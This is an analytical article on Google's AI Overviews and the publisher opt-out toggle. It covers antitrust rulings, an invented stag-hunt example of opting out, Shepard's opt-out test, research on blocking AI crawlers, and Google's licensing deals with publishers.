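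Penske said that AI Overviews appeared on about 20% of the Google searches that linked to its sites. It also said that its revenue from affiliate links, which pay a site when its readers buy something, had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. AI Overviews had been available in the US for less than eight months by then, and the fall may have had other causes. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews send traffic to a wider range of sites.

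In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled, in a case brought by the US government, that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The ruling should make it easier for the companies to show that Google has market power. But the case was mainly about Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, so the ruling didn't decide whether Google had misused its power over publishers.

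The government had also asked Mehta to make Google offer publishers an opt-out from AI training. His September 2025 decision on remedies didn't include one, so American publishers didn't get an opt-out until a year later, through a toggle that Google had first tested in the UK.

The toggle may weaken any claim about the period since it was introduced, because Google can now reply that publishers who stay in AI answers do so by choice. It helps Google less with claims about the two years before that, when publishers had no separate control for AI answers.

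## Does opting out help a publisher?

A site that opts out alone probably ends up worse off. The AI answer usually still appears, because Google can write it from other sites' pages, so the site loses its links there and may win back few readers. One small site that opted out estimated that AI answers had supplied about a fifth of its clicks from Google. Opting out could help more if many publishers did it together, or if the right to opt out made Google pay them to stay. So far few publishers seem to have opted out, and Google signed its best-known deals with publishers before they had that right.

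### Why sites may stay when all would gain by leaving

Search Engine Land points out that AI Overviews and AI Mode don't disappear when a website opts out. Opting out only changes which brands can appear in them.

The invented gardening site gets 98 visits from every 1,000 searches about weedy lawns, 90 from its ordinary result and 8 from its link in the Overview. Without an Overview it would get 140. Suppose a rival site has the same figures, and Google needs material from at least one of them to write a useful Overview. Suppose also that if only one site opts out, 2 of its 8 Overview visitors click its ordinary result instead, 4 click the rival's link, and 2 click nothing.

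| Visits per 1,000 searches (invented figures) | Rival stays in | Rival opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening site stays in | 98 each | Gardening site 102, rival 92 |
| Gardening site opts out | Gardening site 92, rival 102 | 140 each |

The gardening site loses 6 visits by leaving if its rival stays, but gains 38 if the rival leaves too, because it gets 140 visits instead of 102. The two owners would both leave if they trusted each other; otherwise, they might both stay and get 98 visits each. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

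With a single rival, a publisher gains on average by opting out if the rival is more than about 14% likely to do the same, because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss. With ten rivals, any of which could supply the Overview, the publisher gains only if all ten opt out. If they decide independently, each must be about 82% likely to opt out for the publisher to gain on average. With 100 rivals, the figure is about 98%. The median Overview in Xu and colleagues' study had eight links, so Google often has plenty of replacements.

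Publishers could try to agree to leave together, but competitors who jointly refuse to supply a company may break competition law themselves.

More visible links give a site more to lose by leaving. If a redesign doubled each site's visits from the Overview to 16, and the same proportions of those visitors went elsewhere when a site left, each site would get 106 visits if it stayed and 94 if it left alone. Leaving alone would therefore lose it 12 visits, twice as many as before, and it would gain on average by leaving only if its rival were at least about 32% likely to leave too. Both sites would still be well short of 140 visits.

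David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they stay in voluntarily, without a different exchange of value (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). This is one observer's reading of Google's motives, but the arithmetic would be the same whatever they were.

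### When the example breaks down

The example assumes that the Overview disappears once both sites leave. Google might instead write it from a forum, a government page or a weedkiller manufacturer's website. Each gardening site would then get about 92 visits, and leaving would never gain either site visits, even if both owners cooperated.

It also assumes that the sites would be better off without the Overview. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment supports this for websites as a whole, since hiding Overviews raised clicks. Readers might not lose much. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, quotes their finding that Overviews brought "no measurable improvements in perceived search quality or ease of finding information". But some sites gain from Overviews, such as one that would never reach the first page of ordinary results, and these have no reason to opt out.

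Exclusive material changes the calculation most. If the gardening site were the only one to have tested 40 weedkillers, and Google couldn't write a useful answer without its results, the site could remove the Overview by opting out on its own. Its visits would rise from 98 to 140, whatever its rivals did. Because the toggle works on folders, a newspaper could in principle exclude its investigations and leave its recipes in.

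This advantage lasts only until other sites repeat the findings. Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, imagine a subscription newspaper that spends years uncovering an elected official's wrongdoing and has opted out. Rivals write up the story without doing any new reporting. The AI Overview then summarises and links to the rivals' articles, so the newspaper gets neither the credit nor the visits. A site whose statistics change every day would keep its advantage longer than one with a single big story.

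### One site that opted out

Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search, opted his own site out for 28 days and then opted back in. Shepard (2026), in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, reports that the site's links disappeared from AI answers within an hour. Those links had been getting 500 to 1,000 impressions a day, about 10% of the site's total in Google Search. In the example he shows, the site still ranked first in the ordinary results after losing three links in the AI answer above them.

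Search Console didn't yet separate clicks on AI answers from other clicks. Shepard therefore estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks while it was out with its total while it was in:

| Shepard's site | Estimate |
|---|---|
| CTR of its links in AI answers | 0.9%, with a range of 0.7% to 1.1% |
| CTR across Google Search | 0.4% |
| Share of clicks that came from AI answers | 21% |
| Extra clicks on its ordinary results while it was in AI answers | 2.3% |

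The range for CTR implies that the share of clicks could be anywhere from about 16% to 26%.

The last row is the most surprising because Shepard found that the site's ordinary results did slightly worse while it was opted out. In the invented example, a site that opts out wins back 2 of its 8 Overview visitors through its ordinary result. Shepard suggests that people trust a site more when they see it twice on the same page, and reports that the drop was largest for the pages that appeared most often in AI answers. Adding this drop to the 21% gives his estimate that AI answers were responsible for about 23% of the site's search clicks.

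Southern was right to call the 2.3% lift in ordinary clicks only "possible", because the figures are too small to settle whether opting out helps. If 500 to 1,000 impressions were 10% of the total, the site had 5,000 to 10,000 impressions a day, which at a 0.4% click-through rate means only 20 to 40 clicks. Over 28 days, the lift would be about 10 to 20 extra clicks, while the total number of clicks would typically vary by 20 to 30 by chance.

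The 21% is more reliable because it represents roughly 120 to 235 clicks over the four weeks, more than chance would normally produce. A seasonal change or a shift in rankings could still account for some of it. Shepard also warns that other sites may get very different results, and that his own site had been optimized to win links in AI answers.

Wilson-Beales describes the AI clicks that Search Console now shows as the clicks "exposed" by opting out. A site could lose fewer clicks than this, because some of those readers might arrive through the ordinary results instead, and the site might also win back readers whom the figure leaves out. A publisher with many similar folders could learn more by excluding a random half of them for a few months and comparing the two halves' total search clicks. This comparison would be fairer than Shepard's because both halves would go through the same season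 and ranking updates.

### A place in Top Stories

John Shehata of NewzDash expects the opt-out toggle to remove news publishers from Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews, as well as from the links in the AI answer itself. Google hasn't confirmed that the toggle affects Top Stories.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* reported that a Top Stories box inside an AI Overview replaces the usual one. Google never showed both in the results that NewzDash tracked. Publishers that opt out might therefore have nowhere else on the page to appear in a similar form. If Shehata is right, they would lose their chance of a Top Stories link on roughly one in six or seven of the US trending-news pages that have the box.

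### How many sites have left

There is no public count of sites that have opted out, though Google's reports to the CMA may eventually provide one.

Until then, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns Trusted Reviews. According to Abu-Fadel, Dicker said publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it produced. Josh Muncke of The Economist Group said his team hadn't tested the controls either. Carly Steven, who runs commercial editorial at the Daily Mail, saw a case for staying, saying it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are". Her employer is one of Google's fiercest critics and reported the 89% drop in click-through rate.

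Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a UK trade body for magazines, said another obstacle is that publishers must opt out of all of Google's AI search features or none. Buttle thinks this matters especially for Discover, where a publisher might want to stay while leaving AI Overviews.

Publishers no longer need to wait for click data. In early November Google hadn't said whether publishers outside the UK would get the data, but its December release was worldwide, as Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) noted. Dicker had worried that the figures would arrive just before Black Friday, when few publishers would risk an experiment. They arrived on 1 December, four days after Black Friday but still during the Christmas shopping season.

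### When publishers blocked AI crawlers

Publishers were much more willing to block AI companies' crawlers in 2023. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that about 75% of the leading news publishers it studied blocked them, starting in the middle of that year. Chatbots sent publishers very few visitors at the time, so publishers seemed to have little traffic to lose by blocking the crawlers.

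Opting out may have hurt publishers more than they expected. Zhao and Berman compared the change in visits at publishers that blocked crawlers with the change over the same weeks at publishers that hadn't yet blocked them or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, large publishers had about 7% fewer weekly visits than the comparison implied they would have had otherwise.

Some of the lost visits could have come from the crawlers themselves. To check, Zhao and Berman used a panel that records US households' browsing and again found a fall of about 7%. That estimate is less precise, so the evidence that publishers lost human readers is weaker than the evidence that their total traffic fell. Some of the publishers lifted their blocks in 2024.

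Zhao and Berman attribute the fall mainly to chatbots mentioning the publishers less often, so that fewer people thought of visiting them directly. The speed of the fall makes this a little hard to believe. Blocking a crawler doesn't remove articles that an AI company has already collected, and chatbots at the time answered many questions from training that had finished months earlier. Publishers may also have blocked crawlers when they expected to lose readers anyway, which this kind of comparison can't fully rule out.

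The 7% is a poor forecast for Google's opt-out, because the two choices differ in several ways:

| | Blocking AI crawlers in 2023 and early 2024 | Google's opt-out toggle |
|---|---|---|
| What the site leaves | Mainly chatbots and the training of their models | AI answers in Google Search |
| Visits from links at stake | Very few | A noticeable share on some sites |
| Effect on AI training | Meant to prevent it | None |
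| What makes the choice effective | AI companies' willingness to respect robots.txt | Google's own systems, with a binding order in the UK |

Zhao and Berman deliberately ended their main analysis before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. A site that leaves Google's AI answers today gives up more links than the publishers they studied did. But it keeps its ordinary results on the same page, where some of the same readers can still find it.

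### Cohen and Davies's case against the opt-out

In an April 2026 article, published while the CMA was still deciding what to order, Cohen and Davies argue that regulators were trying to solve the wrong problem. Publishers had complained that they couldn't refuse to let Google use their pages, but Cohen and Davies think the main harm is that Google keeps readers on its own page. Websites used to compete for those readers through their rankings and the appeal of their links, but now they all sit below an answer that Google wrote. An opt-out changes which pages go into that answer but doesn't remove it.

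The invented example bears this out. The Overview costs the gardening site 42 visits if it stays in and 48 if it leaves alone.

They also call the choice an illusion. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold that an extra option makes people freer only if it is worth choosing, and they see no commercial reason to choose this one. They cite Seer Interactive's data, in which sites with a link in an Overview had almost three times the click-through rate of sites without one, but the data can't show that the link caused the difference. Shepard's test is more direct evidence that opting out reduces clicks, though it covered only one site.

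Cohen and Davies also warn of harm to readers and democracy. If authoritative sites opt out, AI answers may rely on worse sources or on second-hand reports. If publishers on one side of politics opt out more often than those on the other, the answers may become slanted. A government or wealthy owner that wants influence more than advertising revenue would be willing to stay in.

These warnings don't fit easily with the rest of the argument. If opting out badly damages a publisher's own business, few will do it, and the answers won't change much. If enough publishers leave to make the answers noticeably worse, Google has a reason to offer them better terms, and the opt-out helps publishers more than Cohen and Davies expect. Opting out could both hurt publishers and worsen the answers only in narrower cases, such as a specialist subject with two or three good sites, or a political slant that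 arises because one side's publishers have other income.

They propose three alternatives, with reservations about each.

If regulators insist on giving publishers a choice, Cohen and Davies would rather make Google get publishers' permission before using their pages than let publishers opt out, though they don't endorse this as a good outcome. Requiring permission could make a difference in a stag hunt, where each site does best to stay out only if the other does too. If both gardening sites start outside the Overview, each gets 140 visits, and one that joins alone drops to 102. But if one joins anyway, perhaps because Google pays it or because it ranks too low to get visits otherwise, the other does better by joining too.

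A competition authority could order Google to stop showing AI Overviews. This would deal with the lost traffic directly and need little monitoring, but the authority would have to prove that no milder measure would work. Google could offer to move Overviews down the page instead, since those lower down made no measurable difference to clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Davies writes in Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* that authorities should consider restricting Overviews temporarily while they investigate, because some publishers may not survive a long case.

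One option is for Google to pay publishers a licence fee for using their work in AI Overviews. Cohen and Davies think this would be fair, but would include it only as part of a larger package. The fee would probably be less than the revenue publishers had lost, wouldn't bring readers back, and could make publishers financially dependent on Google.

### Does the right to leave help publishers get paid?

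MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out* (2026) reports that the CMA thinks publishers are now in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google. A publisher can now threaten to withhold its work from AI answers without also giving up its place in ordinary search results, so it would lose much less by following through.

Even if a publisher would lose less by opting out, threatening to do so helps it only if losing its material would matter to Google. Google has no reason to pay the gardening site to stay when the rival's page will do just as well. It has more reason to pay a news agency or a newspaper whose material others can't quickly replace. So even if the CMA is right about publishers with unusual material, the opt-out may do little for the rest.

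Google announced AI deals with publishers including the Guardian and the Washington Post in December 2025, and the Financial Times joined in February 2026. Tobitt reports that the deals are "believed to involve cash payments", but gives no amounts or contract lengths. The deals include extended display rights, which presumably let Google show more of an article than a search snippet would, and new ways of delivering content, such as APIs that send articles directly to Google's systems.

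Jon Slade, the Financial Times's chief executive, said Google would use the newspaper's journalism in several AI pilots, but that it was too early to tell where they would lead. At the same conference, Sulina Connal said Google was testing different kinds of deals and planned both "more focused" ones and a "slightly more scaled approach".

These deals are weak evidence for the CMA's view, because the December group came before the CMA had proposed an opt-out. The Financial Times announced its deal two weeks after the proposal, but Slade called the negotiations "a long road", so they had probably begun before it. The prospect of regulation may have encouraged Google, as the CMA had been considering measures for publishers since the previous June. But as far as is known, Google has mostly bought extras: fuller display, direct delivery and material for pilots. The deals don't show that it will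 pay for the ordinary use of web pages in AI Overviews, which is what most publishers want to be paid for.

The newer deals that Tobitt reported in July prevent publishers from opting out. Google would hardly ask for that if it thought the right to opt out was worthless, so the deals give the CMA's view some support. They also weaken the publishers that haven't signed. Once a large rival has promised to stay, Google has a good source for its answers whatever the others do, and the gardening site in the invented example would simply lose 6 visits by leaving.
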